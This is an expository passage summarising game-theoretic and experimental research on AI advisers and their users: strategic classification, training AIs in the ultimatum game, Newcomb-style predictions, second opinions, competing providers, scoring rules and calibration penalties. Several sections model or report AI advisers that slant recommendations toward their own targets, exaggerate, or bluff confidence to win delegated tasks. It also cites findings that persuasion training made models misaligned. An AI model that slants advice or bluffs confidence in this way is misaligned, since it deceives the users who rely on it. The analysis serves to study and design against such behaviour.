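The user in the film example knows exactly how the site works, but real users have to guess. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) found that people make mistakes even when they can see what the algorithm weighs.

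Researchers asked 100 Americans to advise a relative on preparing a college application that an AI system would assess. Participants saw a bar chart of the true weights the system gave to each part of the application, then divided ten hours of preparation among the parts. Each of the first four hours spent on a part raised its score by 5 points, each of the next four by 2.5 points, and any further hour by 1 point.

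If the résumé has a weight of 75% and the cover letter 25%, each of the first four hours on the résumé adds 3.75 points to the total, and each of the next four adds about 1.9. A first hour on the cover letter adds 1.25, less than any of those eight hours but more than the 0.75 from a ninth hour on the résumé. The best plan is therefore eight hours on the résumé and two on the cover letter, which was also the right answer in the study's version with two unequal parts.

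| Parts of the application | Participants | Found the best plan |
|---|---|---|
| Two, similar weights | 27 | 21 |
| Four, similar weights | 25 | 14 |
| Two, unequal weights | 24 | 5 |
| Four, unequal weights | 24 | 1 |

When the parts had unequal weights, people spent too little time on the most important one. They fell short by an average of 2.1 hours when there were two parts and 4.1 hours when there were four. With four unequally weighted parts, any time spent on the least important one was wasted, but 18 of the 24 participants spent some time on it.

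Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this to people underestimating large weights and overestimating small ones, but the study can't rule out other explanations. Participants also had to keep track of diminishing returns, and some may just have disliked leaving any part untouched. When there were two parts with similar weights, the participants who chose badly all spent too much time on the résumé, which had the lower starting score.

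The harm from such a mistake depends on how the score is used. With the weights in the example above, someone who spent six hours on the résumé and four on the cover letter would still achieve 95% of the possible improvement. But if the system accepts only applicants above a fixed score, a small shortfall can waste the whole effort. Suppose an applicant needs 10 more points and thinks the two parts count equally. They raise the cover letter by 20 points and expect to pass, but their score rises by only 5. If they had raised the résumé by 20 points instead, they would have gained 15 and passed.

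Ebrahimi and colleagues show in their model that an organisation can end up worse off when applicants are bad at influencing its algorithm. The applicants who fall short may be mostly qualified, while some unqualified applicants overshoot and get in. This can happen even when the organisation knows about these mistakes and adjusts its algorithm for them.

### Training an AI for other people's benefit

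Unlike the strategic user of the film site, who cares only about their own feed, people who know they are training an AI may also care about how it will treat others. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) studied this in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*. Like Dvorak and colleagues, they used the ultimatum game, in which rejecting an offered split leaves both players with nothing. Participants responded to offers from people or from an AI, and some learned that their responses would train an AI to make such offers.

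WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* describes five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants and payouts of $1 to $6. Participants who thought they were training an AI held out for fair offers more often, even though this cost them money. A selfish person would turn down $2 only if the AI might offer them more in future, but participants changed their behaviour whether or not they could benefit from the AI's training. The title of an earlier paper by the same researchers, *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, also reflects this pattern.

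The change also persisted after training ended. Participants who had trained an AI continued to behave the same way when they played again, even though they knew their responses would no longer train one. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the behaviour had become a habit, although some people may have wanted to be consistent. Either way, people's experience of training one system could affect the data that other systems learn from. If a chatbot is trained on user ratings, those ratings might partly reflect what people want it to learn instead of what helped them.

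*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) tested whether people work out what is in their own interest when they train an AI. Participants trained an AI to respond to offers rather than make them. In some cases, the AI would later respond to the participants' own offers. A selfish participant should then accept low offers, because this earns money now and teaches the AI to accept low offers from them later. But across three experiments, participants rejected unfair offers. This supports the earlier finding that fairness guides people when they train an AI, but it isn't an independent replication, since the same three researchers ran both studies.

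### Trying to match a prediction already made

The people in these studies could at least hope to change what an AI would do later. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) looked at people who acted as if they could influence a prediction an AI had already made. They based their experiments on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle the philosopher Robert Nozick discussed in 1969.

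In their version, Box A contained $1 and Box B contained either $3 or nothing. Participants could take both boxes or only Box B. The researchers told them that an AI system had already predicted their choice. Box B contained $3 if the AI had predicted that they would take only that box, and was empty if it had predicted that they would take both. The researchers also said that participants could no longer change the contents, but did not say how accurate the AI was.

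The argument for taking both boxes is that the contents are fixed, so taking both always pays $1 more than taking Box B alone. The argument for taking only Box B is that the choice is evidence of what the AI predicted. If the AI is usually right, people who take only Box B will usually find $3 in it, while people who take both will usually find it empty. On this reasoning, taking only Box B is better if the AI is right more than two thirds of the time.

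In the comparison groups, a random device decided what went into Box B. The table shows how many people took only Box B.

| Experiment | Random device | AI prediction |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 26.0% | 41.0% |
| Second experiment, without interaction | 15.3% | 45.0% |
| Second experiment, with interaction | 15.3% | 42.0% |

In the interactive version, participants in the AI group first answered personal questions from a chatbot that was instructed to end by claiming to know what they would do next. The conversation made no clear difference, so just telling people that an AI had predicted their choice was enough to change their behaviour.

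None of the AI systems made a real prediction. In the first experiment, the software always "predicted" that the participant would take only Box B, so everyone who took only that box received $3 when they could have had $4 by taking both. Naito and Shirado calculate that choices in the AI groups reduced earnings by 10.7% to 42.9% compared with everyone taking both boxes. The lower figure applies if Box B is always full and the higher one if it is always empty. If the AI could have predicted people well, those who took only Box B might have earned more than those who took both.

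### Why people gave up the dollar

Naito and Shirado think the AI led people to treat their own choice as evidence of what it had predicted. Participants' beliefs only partly support this. In the second experiment, people in the AI groups thought on average that the AI would be right about 62% of the time, with no clear difference between those who took one box and those who took both. At 62%, even someone who treats their choice as evidence would expect to earn more by taking both boxes ($2.14 on average) than by taking Box B alone ($1.86).

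Some participants also misunderstood how to beat the AI. One got the impression from the chat that the AI would predict the option with the guaranteed dollar, "so I chose the other option". But if the AI had predicted the option with the guaranteed dollar, Box B would have been empty and the participant would have received nothing. The paper gives such explanations as examples but doesn't count them, so it isn't clear how much of the effect they account for. Unfamiliarity with AI doesn't seem to explain the effect, because people with higher AI literacy were more likely to take only Box B.

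Human predictions can have the same effect. In another experiment, 303 people imagined situations such as a job search. One company had already decided whether to hire them, based on a prediction of whether they would interview elsewhere, so turning down another company's interview couldn't change that decision. Across three situations, people chose the equivalent of taking only Box B in 10.6% of cases without a prediction, 26.7% when an AI had made one and 36.6% when a human expert had.

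### When the prediction is repeated

In the last experiment, 201 people made the box choice five times and learned after each round what the AI had predicted. For half of them, it always predicted that they would take only Box B, so Box B was always full. The share taking only Box B stayed about the same over the five rounds. Anyone who took only Box B every time received $3 each round and saw that the prediction was correct, so they had no sign that taking both boxes would have paid more.

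For the other half, the AI always predicted that they would take both, so Box B was always empty. More people learned to take both, but in the final round 30.6% still took only Box B. This was twice the rate with the random device in the second experiment, although those participants had chosen only once. Naito and Shirado conclude that the effect persists even after the AI repeatedly predicts wrongly. However, the AI was wrong only when someone took Box B alone, so people who had switched between the options had also seen it predict correctly.

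The AI's predictions also appeared to become more accurate, although they never changed. They matched people's choices 50.7% of the time in the first round and 59.2% in the last, mainly because people who kept finding Box B empty started taking both boxes, as the AI had predicted. An operator who looked only at these figures might conclude that the system had learned to predict people better.

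## When the user can ask a second adviser

Users can also respond to an AI adviser by asking another one. An employee might read a sales forecast from the company's planning system and then ask ChatGPT for a second opinion, which could expose a slanted forecast. But an adviser that expects this can adjust its recommendation beforehand.

### An adviser that expects a second opinion

Liu and Sinchaisri, in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, model an adviser that wants the user's final estimate to land on a target, which may be the truth or a number that suits the adviser. The user may also consult a personal AI such as ChatGPT. The adviser can predict the personal AI's answer by asking it the same question, but doesn't know whether this user will consult it.

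The user takes a weighted average of their own initial estimate, called the prior, and any advice they receive. The prior has a weight of 1, the adviser's recommendation a weight of *a* and the personal AI's answer a weight of *b*. The weights *a* and *b* reflect how precise the user thinks each source is compared with the prior.

estimate without the personal AI = (prior + *a* × recommendation) / (1 + *a*)

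estimate with the personal AI = (prior + *a* × recommendation + *b* × AI's answer) / (1 + *a* + *b*)

The adviser's loss is the squared distance between the user's estimate and the target. Its best recommendation is:

recommendation = target + (target − prior) / *a* + *c* × (target − AI's answer)

The second term makes up for the user's attachment to the prior, much as a single adviser exaggerates to a user who under-reacts. The third pushes against the personal AI. How hard it pushes depends on the probability of consultation, *p*, and on relative trust, *t* = *b* / (1 + *a*), which compares the personal AI's weight with the weight of everything else:

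*c* = (1 + 1/*a*) × *p* × *t* / [(1 − *p*) × (1 + *t*)² + *p*]

The expected loss that remains is:

loss = *p* × (1 − *p*) × *t*² / [(1 − *p*) × (1 + *t*)² + *p*] × (target − AI's answer)²

Suppose an employee expects to sell 100 units of a product, and the planning system's target is also 100. ChatGPT's answer will be 120. The employee thinks the system is as precise as their own guess and ChatGPT is twice as precise, so *a* is 1, *b* is 2 and *t* is 1. If there is a 50% chance that the employee asks ChatGPT, *c* is 0.4 and the system recommends 92.

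An employee who doesn't ask estimates 96, halfway between 100 and 92. One who asks estimates (100 + 92 + 2 × 120) / 4 = 108. These estimates miss the target by 4 and 8, so the expected squared loss is 40. If the system had recommended 100, the estimates would have been 100 and 110, and the expected loss 50. The table shows the same calculation for other probabilities of asking.

| Chance that the user asks | Best recommendation | Estimate if they don't ask | Estimate if they ask | Adviser's expected loss | Loss from recommending 100 |
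|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 96.9 | 98.5 | 109.2 | 23 | 25 |
| 50% | 92 | 96 | 108 | 40 | 50 |
| 67% | 86.7 | 93.3 | 106.7 | 44 | 67 |
| 90% | 72.3 | 86.2 | 103.1 | 28 | 90 |
| 100% | 60 | – | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The system hits its target by recommending 100 if the employee never asks ChatGPT, and by recommending 60 if the employee always asks, because 60 exactly offsets ChatGPT's answer. If the employee only sometimes asks, the system has to choose one recommendation for both cases, and any number between 60 and 100 misses the target in both. The loss is highest when the chance of consultation is 1 − 1/(*t* + 2), which is two thirds here.

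More trust in the personal AI always increases the adviser's loss, but it doesn't always make the adviser push harder. If the employee gave ChatGPT almost all the weight, pushing against it would achieve little, so the adviser would recommend close to 100 and have an expected loss of about 200. The loss also grows if ChatGPT's answers are harder to predict. If they varied around 120 with a standard deviation of 10, the expected loss would rise from 40 to 52.5.

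### What this does to the user

When the adviser's target is the truth, its loss is also the user's, and shifting its answer to offset ChatGPT's error helps users on average. But it harms those who never consult ChatGPT, who end up at 96 instead of the right answer, 100.

Suppose that ChatGPT's figure of 120 is right, and that the planning system aims for 100 for its own reasons, such as a tight budget. An employee who is certain to ask ChatGPT ends up at 100, the same as one who never asks. In this model, a second opinion gives no protection if the adviser can predict with certainty that the user will get it and what it will be. If the system estimates a 50% chance that the employee will ask, an employee who asks ends up at 108, and one who doesn't ends up at 96.

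These results depend on Liu and Sinchaisri's assumption that the user does not try to decode the recommendation. The employee gives a recommendation of 60 the same weight as one of 100, even when their own guess is 100 and ChatGPT says 120. A real person might well start to distrust the system.

A sophisticated employee who knows the system's formula and has seen ChatGPT's answer can work backwards from 92 to 100, the only target that would produce that recommendation. If the employee also knows that the system is aiming for the truth, they can adopt 100 and be exactly right. The system would then have no reason to disguise its estimate and could simply recommend 100.

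If the system has its own agenda, the employee hears only what serves that agenda. The employee and the system would then be playing the cheap-talk game again.

### A forecasting game with two AIs

Liu and Sinchaisri also ran an online forecasting game with 69 people as part of a university course. In each of 32 rounds, participants played a city manager and forecast a number, such as how many applications a grant programme would receive. They made a first forecast, could get advice and then made a final forecast. The game labelled the advice as coming from an "enterprise AI" (the adviser in the model), a personal AI or a human expert, but the researchers had fixed all the numbers beforehand.

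When participants saw advice from both AIs, they gave about 35% of the weight in their final forecasts to their own first forecast, 37% to the enterprise AI and 28% to the personal AI. That is a relative trust of 0.39, with a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.60. In the sales example, this would reduce the system's expected loss from 40 to about 10.

In ten rounds, participants had to type a code within a few seconds to see the personal AI's advice. They got the advice in 51% of rounds with a four-character code but 20% of rounds with the longest code and the shortest time limit. In the hardest version, 31 of the 58 attempts failed. Everyone saw the codes in the same order and with the same tasks, so the extra effort may not fully explain the decline.

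Asking for a second opinion was largely a personal habit. Over the ten rounds, 20 people never obtained the personal AI's advice and three always did. In the two rounds with the shortest code, 28 people never obtained it, 29 obtained it both times and 12 obtained it once. About 34 would have obtained it once if everyone had been equally likely to do so in each round. In the model, the adviser's loss comes from not knowing who will ask. An adviser with records of individual users could learn their habits, tailor its recommendation to each one and avoid much of that loss.

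The last part of the game tested the enterprise AI recommendations designed to cancel the personal AI's error. If the right answer was 100 and the personal AI recommended 120, the enterprise AI recommended 80. Average error was about 5.5 lower with this adjusted advice, but the 95% interval runs from 15.4 lower to 4.5 higher, so the improvement could be due to chance. Only 37 of the 69 participants did better with the adjusted advice.

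The adjustment fell short partly because people kept about a third of their own first forecast, along with much of its error. The model's best recommendation allows for this, but the researchers used a simpler rule. They also calculated the adjusted advice from the correct answer, which a real adviser wouldn't have. Participants didn't know about the adjustment, and the enterprise AI was trying to help them, so the game can't show how people respond to an adviser with its own agenda or whether they would recognize that agenda.

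### Two advisers in the cheap-talk game

The personal AI in this model does not act strategically. When both advisers do, each has to consider what the other will say, which can help the user.

In the laptop example, suppose two shopping assistants both know the right price and want the user to spend $100 too much. The user asks both and follows the lower figure. If both assistants tell the truth, neither gains by raising its figure alone, because the user would follow the other one. Precise and truthful advice is therefore an equilibrium, which it cannot be with one assistant. According to *Threshold Tests as Quality Signals* (2021), economists showed in 2001 and 2002 that several senders can fully reveal the truth even in cheap talk.

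But the user can't rely on this equilibrium. If both assistants add $100, a user who follows the lower figure overspends by the $100 both retailers want, and neither assistant has a reason to lower its figure. The user would then have to subtract, which restarts the spiral of exaggeration and discounting. Two assistants built on the same model could easily end up raising their figures together.

*A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026) makes the more general point that in cheap talk, one adviser can always babble while the user ignores it, so every outcome possible with a single adviser is still possible with two. A second adviser makes better outcomes possible but doesn't guarantee them.

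### When competition guarantees good advice

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) does give a guarantee, using a model closer to Bayesian persuasion. Each AI provider commits to a rule for how its AI will converse. The user knows these rules and responds optimally. The providers care about what the user decides, regardless of which AI the user listened to.

The main condition is that some weighted average of the providers' payoffs, with no negative weights, matches the user's payoff for every action in every situation, apart from a constant. This can hold even if no single provider shares the user's aims.

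The paper's example is a doctor whose AI advisers come from drug companies. Each company wants patients to recover but also wants to sell its own drug. Suppose, for illustration, that there are two drugs and 100 patients, and each drug is right for 50 of them. Each company gains 1 for every patient who gets the right drug and 2 for every patient who gets its own drug. Because every patient gets one drug or the other, the two companies' sales gains always total 200. The average of their payoffs is therefore the number of correct treatments plus a constant 100, as the condition requires.

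Suppose company A's AI recommends drug A to 70 of 100 patients, so 80 get the right drug. The doctor uses this AI because company B's is worse. Company A's payoff is 220 and company B's is 140. Company B can offer an AI that is right for 90 patients and recommends drug B to 60. The doctor switches, and company B's payoff rises to 210. Company A can respond with an AI that is right for 95 patients and slightly favours drug A. The companies keep responding to each other in this way until the advice is right for all 100 patients.

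The proof uses the same idea. Suppose the doctor were doing worse than with a perfectly aligned AI. If either company switched to offering such an AI, the doctor would use it and do better, which would raise the average of the companies' payoffs. At least one company would therefore gain by switching, so the original situation wasn't an equilibrium.

If the average differs from the user's payoff by at most ε, the user's expected payoff is at most 2ε below what a perfectly aligned adviser would provide. This holds whenever the user evaluates the advisers in advance and then uses only the best one. If the user consults all of them before each decision, Collina and colleagues need a further condition, for example that a single well-meaning adviser could lead the user to the best action.

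The providers also have to respond to each other. The paper shows this with a prosecutor and a defence lawyer who advise a judge. The defendant is guilty with probability two thirds, and the judge gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The prosecutor's and defence lawyer's payoffs add up exactly to the judge's, so the condition holds.

If each side plans its advice as if it were the only adviser, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because a judge without information would convict anyway. The defence describes all of the innocent defendants and half of the guilty ones as innocent. The judge then averages 5/3, compared with 2 under full information. Always convicting without hearing from anyone would also average 5/3, so hearing both sides doesn't help the judge here.

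### Advisers that share a bias

The guarantee fails when all the advisers are biased in the same direction. For example, if some patients need no drug, both drug companies still gain when the doctor prescribes something, so every weighted average of their payoffs includes a reward for prescribing.

In the tablet example, the tablet suits 30 shoppers in 100, and a single assistant does best by recommending it to those 30 and to 30 others. Now suppose there are two assistants whose operators split the commission on every tablet sold, whichever assistant the shopper used. If one assistant became more accurate, shoppers would switch to it and buy fewer tablets, so its operator would lose money. Both assistants therefore keep recommending the tablet to 60 shoppers, and shoppers still gain nothing from the advice.

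The result changes if each operator earns commission only on its own assistant's sales. When both assistants follow the same rule and split the shoppers, each sells 30 tablets. If one assistant cut its wrong recommendations from 30 to 29, it would be slightly more accurate, attract all the shoppers and sell 59 tablets. The other would then have to improve too, and this would continue until neither made any wrong recommendations. So a shared bias does most harm when operators profit from the user's decision but gain nothing when the user chooses their assistant.

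Checking two biased advisers against each other can help the advisers. In *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk* (2021), two experts with the same preferences carry out the same investigation, and the decision-maker punishes them if their reports conflict. The experts then do as well as if they could commit to a rule in advance. A single assistant selling a tablet sells nothing if it can't commit to a rule, because nobody believes it. If there were two assistants, shoppers could choose to buy only when both recommended the tablet. Neither assistant could then gain by lying alone, so shoppers would believe them, and sales would reach 60%. The assistants' agreement would be real evidence, but the sellers would get all the benefit.

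A user may also do better by choosing one adviser than by listening to both. *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020) gives an example in which two experts are each almost certainly biased towards implementing a policy. A policymaker who sees both recommendations has an expected payoff close to 0.5. If she instead compares what the experts offer and uses only one expert, her payoff rises to 1. Collina and colleagues point out that this result depends on each expert having some chance of sharing her aims.

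### How different AI providers are

Competing commercial interests can cancel out, as in the example with two drugs. Collina and colleagues also consider providers that all try to serve the user but make independent mistakes. With enough providers, the mistakes average out, but their formula for how many are enough gives large numbers. With 10 possible actions and 10 possible situations, it gives 415 providers to be 95% sure that the average is within 0.1 of the user's payoff, on a scale from 0 to 1. This bound is cautious, so fewer may be enough. But if the providers train on similar data or reward the same kinds of answers, their mistakes won't be independent, and adding more providers won't remove the errors they share.

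The researchers tested how well a mixture of AIs can match a person's preferences. They gave a language model 100 versions of a prompt describing an average film viewer and compared its ratings with real ones. The best weighted combination had 71% to 75% less error than the best single version, but a simple average did worse than the best single version. So a user can't count on getting good advice just by averaging what several AIs say. The theory relies on competition between the providers, so the user doesn't need to know the right weights.

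They also calculated equilibria for small markets with up to six advisers, using a formula that always picked the best adviser in place of a human user. This simulated user always did at least as well as the theory guarantees, and in most cases a second adviser was enough to help considerably.

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to many users with different aims. If providers can treat each user differently, competition protects every user under a condition similar to the original one. If each provider has to offer the same AI to everyone, the advice can be almost useless at equilibrium, because a provider may withhold information from all users to stop some of them from acting on it. Personalisation looked much more dangerous in Williams and colleagues' simulations, where the AI learned which users would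 reward harmful advice. It looks safer in the competition model because users can recognise bad advice and switch providers.

### Whether people can make advisers compete

Real users may not be able to do that. Investors in the fund experiment seemed to judge advice by how convincing it sounded. If people choose between AIs the same way, competition will reward persuasive ones. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reports experiments in which training language models to win over customers, voters or social media audiences made the models misaligned.

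Collina and colleagues did not test their theory on people. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) provides the closest evidence, though its 348 participants got advice from AIs with no stake in the outcome. They predicted, for example, whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They gave an initial answer, saw predictions and explanations from one, three or five AIs, and then gave a final answer. Each AI was right 70% of the time.

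People with three AI advisers were more accurate than people with one, but five advisers were no better than three. When the AIs mostly agreed, people relied on them too much. A single dissenting AI made people less likely to go along with the majority, while wide disagreement confused them. The researchers didn't assign the level of agreement, so cases where the AIs agreed may have differed in other ways.

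Agreement among advisers is weaker evidence when they tend to make the same mistakes. If three AIs are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a unanimous answer is right 93% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, it is right only 70% of the time. The AIs in this experiment had all learned from the same 500 cases, so their mistakes probably overlapped. Users of commercial chatbots seldom know how much the chatbots' training overlaps, or whether the same advertisers fund them.

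## Checking, scoring and other ways to make advice reliable

Several measures can make advice more reliable without adding a second adviser. Some penalize the adviser's operator for wrong reports, and others change what the user knows or who makes the decision.

### Charging the adviser for its errors

In the Confidence Game, the assistant kept its fee even if it failed. A scoring rule instead ties the adviser's payment to how close its forecast came to the outcome. Economists call the rule "proper" if the adviser earns the most, on average, by reporting the probability it believes.

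The most familiar proper rule charges the adviser the squared error. A success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, so a report of 0.7 costs 0.09 after a success and 0.49 after a failure. If the true chance of success is *p* and the adviser reports *r*, then:

average charge = (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The adviser can't change the second term, which depends only on how unpredictable the task is. It can reduce the first term to zero by reporting *p*. With a true chance of 0.3, the average penalty is 0.21 for an honest report and 0.37 for a report of 0.7.

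This works if the outcome becomes known whatever the adviser says, as it does for a weather forecast. But if the coding assistant tells a user that it will probably fail, the user writes the code without it, and nobody finds out whether the assistant was right.

### When a low report escapes the score

In the earlier example, the fee is 2, the adviser succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, and the user delegates when the report is at least 0.7. Suppose the adviser now pays a penalty after each delegated task, equal to the squared error of its report times a multiplier, and pays nothing if the user does the work. If the adviser bluffs to get a hard task delegated, a report of exactly 0.7 carries the lowest expected penalty.

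| Multiplier | Average profit from bluffing on a hard task | Average profit from an honest report on an easy task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 1.64 |
| 10 | −1.70 | 1.10 |
| 25 | −7.25 | −0.25 |

Bluffing is profitable until the multiplier reaches about 5.4, where the average charge (0.37 times the multiplier) equals the fee. Above about 22, even an honest report on an easy task loses money, so the adviser reports low confidence on everything and the user gets no help.

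Between those limits, the user delegates the right tasks but learns little from low reports. The adviser loses nothing by making them, so it has no reason to report an honest 0.3 rather than 0.1 or 0.65.

The multiplier also has to suit the user. If tasks come in every degree of difficulty, only a multiplier of about 9.5 makes the adviser accept exactly those with a chance of success above 0.7. A user who dislikes the work more might want to delegate every task with a chance above 0.5, but with the same multiplier the adviser would turn down those between 0.5 and 0.7.

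Scoring can cause a worse problem when the adviser forecasts several options and the user picks the one that looks best. Suppose plan A works 60% of the time, plan B works 10% of the time, and the adviser tries only to minimize its average penalty. If it reports honestly, the user picks A and the average penalty is 0.24. If it says A has no chance and reports B honestly, the user picks B and the average penalty is 0.09. The adviser gains by steering the user to a plan that fails 90% of the time, because that plan's outcome is easier to predict.

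In theory, users can solve this by sometimes choosing at random. Suppose the user picks the better-looking plan 90% of the time and the other plan 10% of the time, and divides each charge by the chance of picking that plan. The adviser's average charge then includes its errors on both plans in full, whichever looks better, so the adviser again does best by being honest. But the user has to accept the worse plan 10% of the time.

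The user of the coding assistant could likewise delegate one in twenty of the tasks with low reports and multiply the charge for those by 20. The adviser could then no longer avoid being scored by declining work, so a high multiplier on the score would not stop it from accepting easy tasks. A score multiplier of 12 would be enough to prevent bluffing. But an adviser that honestly reported 0.3 and then succeeded in one of these trials would owe about 118, compared with a fee of 2. Its charges would also exceed its fees on average, so the operator would want a fixed payment for taking part.

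If success is easy to judge, a guarantee is simpler. Refunding the fee after each failure isn't enough, because the operator still earns 0.6 on average by bluffing on a hard task. If it also pays the user about 4.67 per failure, it breaks even when the chance of success is 0.7, so it profits from easy tasks and loses money on hard ones. It then has no reason to bluff, and the user doesn't need a confidence report. But someone has to decide what counts as failure, and much advice, such as whether to accept a job offer, never clearly succeeds or fails.

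### When false claims damage a reputation

Few users can set an operator's payment terms, but an operator can lose customers if it has a record of false claims. Guo and Shmaya (2021), in *Costly miscalibration*, model a platform that is penalized when its claims don't match the outcomes. Customers can't see the platform's algorithm, but anyone who collects enough cases can compare the platform's claims with the outcomes.

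Guo and Shmaya compared predictions from Redfin, an American property website, with what happened. Redfin calls a home "hot" if it estimates at least a 70% chance of an accepted offer within two weeks. Of the 2,150 hot homes they tracked in Cook County, Illinois, in March 2018, only 53.1% had an accepted offer within two weeks. The gap is far too large to be chance, but it doesn't show whether Redfin exaggerated on purpose or just predicted badly.

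In the model, the platform's cost is the average gap between its claims and the truth, multiplied by a number that Guo and Shmaya call the cost intensity. When the intensity is zero, the game is cheap talk.

Their results apply to the drawing tablet that suits 30 shoppers in 100. The seller's best rule was to recommend it to 60 shoppers, half of whom it suited. If the assistant truthfully tells each of them that the chance of a good fit is 50%, then by one of the measures Guo and Shmaya use, each further wrong recommendation costs the operator a number of commissions equal to half the intensity. If that is less than one commission, shoppers can't buy every time the tablet is recommended, because the operator would gain by recommending it to more people. The table shows the equilibrium that is best for the operator.

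| Cost intensity | Share of recommended shoppers who buy | Sales per 100 shoppers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 15 |
| 1 | 50% | 30 |
| 2 or more | 100% | 60 |

A stronger penalty for false claims therefore helps the seller, because it makes the recommendations believable. Shoppers still gain nothing in any row. Guo and Shmaya prove more generally that a strong enough penalty gives the sender about as much as it could get by committing to a rule in advance, as in Bayesian persuasion.

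The assistant knows which 30 shoppers the tablet suits, but it can stay perfectly calibrated without telling them. In older models of lying, the sender has to name a specific state, so a high penalty for lying forces it to reveal everything. Here, an accurate but vague claim carries no penalty.

Shoppers could do better by requiring stronger claims before they buy. When the intensity is at least 1, there is another equilibrium in which they buy only if the assistant says the tablet is certain to suit them, and the assistant says so only when it is true. Sales are then 30, and shoppers get the full benefit of the assistant's knowledge. Shoppers lose nothing by refusing a 50% recommendation, but this equilibrium requires all of them to refuse it.

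Demanding standards also make a weak penalty more effective. If the user of the coding assistant delegated only at a report of 0.9, the multiplier needed to deter bluffing would fall from 5.4 to 3.5. Guo and Shmaya give the example of Airbnb's "superhosts", who must cancel fewer than 1% of bookings. If a superhost cancels on a guest, and the guest hears of another recent cancellation, the guest has good reason to doubt the label.

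But extreme claims don't always mean better recommendations. In one of their examples, scaled here to 80 products, 30 products are worth 1 to the customer, 40 are worth −1 and 10 are worth −2. With a strong penalty, the platform recommends the 30 good products and 30 of those worth −1. With a weak penalty, it recommends the 30 good products, 10 of those worth −1 and all 10 worth −2, and describes the remaining 30 as certainly worth −1. That description differs so much from its claim about the recommended group that moving even a few products between the groups would make the claim clearly false. Customers only break even in both cases.

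The penalty doesn't always eliminate inflated claims either. In another example, the platform says that half of its products are certain to be good, but only half of those are good. Customers know that "certain" means a 50% chance and buy anyway, so the exaggeration doesn't mislead them, as in the simple model of the hotel prices.

To impose such a penalty, outsiders need a lot of data. If an adviser claims a rate of 70% and the true rate is 53%, a standard statistical test needs about 50 cases to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If the true rate is 65%, it needs more than 500. Few individual users see that many outcomes from one adviser. Outsiders can look up house sales in public records, but there is no similar record of whether each shopper bought the right laptop.

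The records can also be lopsided, because users' decisions determine which cases enter them. In *Naive calibration*, Antler and Bachi (2026) model someone who learns what a signal means from past cases, but whose own actions affect which cases she records. For example, a user who never delegates after a low report won't discover that some of those reports were too low.

### Getting users to check

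Users can also check an answer before they act on it. If a wrong answer would cost someone $10 and checking costs $1, they should check whenever the chance of an error is above 10%. They can use the AI's confidence report to judge this if the report is honest.

Doula and colleagues (2026) argue in *Uncertainty is a Strategic Signal in Human–AI Decision Making* that designers should treat an AI's stated uncertainty as a move in a repeated game, because it shapes users' habits. Their framework specifies what signals of uncertainty the interface gives, how the user can respond (for example, by accepting or verifying an answer) and how the consequences shape later behaviour. It is meant to teach users to rely on the AI differently depending on the signal. In a pilot study with 180 participants, this mechanism increased verification and sharply reduced blind acceptance of wrong answers.

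The AI in that pilot followed a fixed reporting rule, so it couldn't raise its stated confidence to avoid being checked. How often a strategic adviser bluffs depends on how often users check it, and vice versa. In the coding example, a user who delegates a hard task averages 1 instead of 5, so catching a bluff gains the user 4. If each check takes away 1, checking high reports is worthwhile only when more than a quarter of them are bluffs.

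Suppose the operator earns 2 from an uncaught bluff and loses 10 in future business from a caught one. Bluffing becomes unprofitable once users check more than one in six high reports. But if the adviser never bluffed, users would have no reason to check, and bluffing would be profitable again. In equilibrium, a quarter of high reports are bluffs and users check one in six.

In this equilibrium, doubling the operator's loss to 20 leads users to check less often, about one report in eleven, but doesn't reduce the bluffing. Lowering the cost of a check from 1 to 0.4 would reduce bluffs to a tenth of high reports.

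Better tools can make checking easier, but their design affects what people believe. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), 162 Americans judged whether AI-generated answers were correct, using one of three kinds of supporting information. On average, they accepted 64.7% to 86.5% of the answers, depending on the kind. The researchers excluded responses where participants seemed not to have used the information, so these figures don't show how often people would choose to look at it.

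### Telling users how accurate the AI is

Users could check advice less if they knew how often the adviser was right. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) tested this with transcripts from *To Tell the Truth*, an American television show of the 1950s. On the show, three contestants all claimed to be the same person, and only the real one had to answer questions truthfully. In the study, 545 Americans each read five transcripts and tried to identify the real person. They then saw an AI's guesses and could switch to them.

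The AI was based on GPT-4 and had guessed correctly in 56% of 132 transcripts. The researchers made sets of five transcripts in which it was right once, twice or three times. They told about half of the participants how accurate it was on their set.

| AI's accuracy | Participants knew it | First guesses correct | Switched to the AI's guess | Final guesses correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 30.1% | 21.5% | 25.5% |
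| 20% | Yes | 25.5% | 13.6% | 25.1% |
| 40% | No | 39.8% | 24.3% | 37.5% |
| 40% | Yes | 41.8% | 17.1% | 44.0% |
| 60% | No | 37.4% | 24.9% | 47.9% |
| 60% | Yes | 36.2% | 22.9% | 46.2% |

Participants who didn't know the AI's accuracy expected it to be right about 60% of the time, whichever AI they had, so they relied on the worst AI almost as much as on the best. Telling people the accuracy made them switch less often to the advice of the two weaker AIs. It made no clear difference for the best AI, which was about as accurate as people expected.

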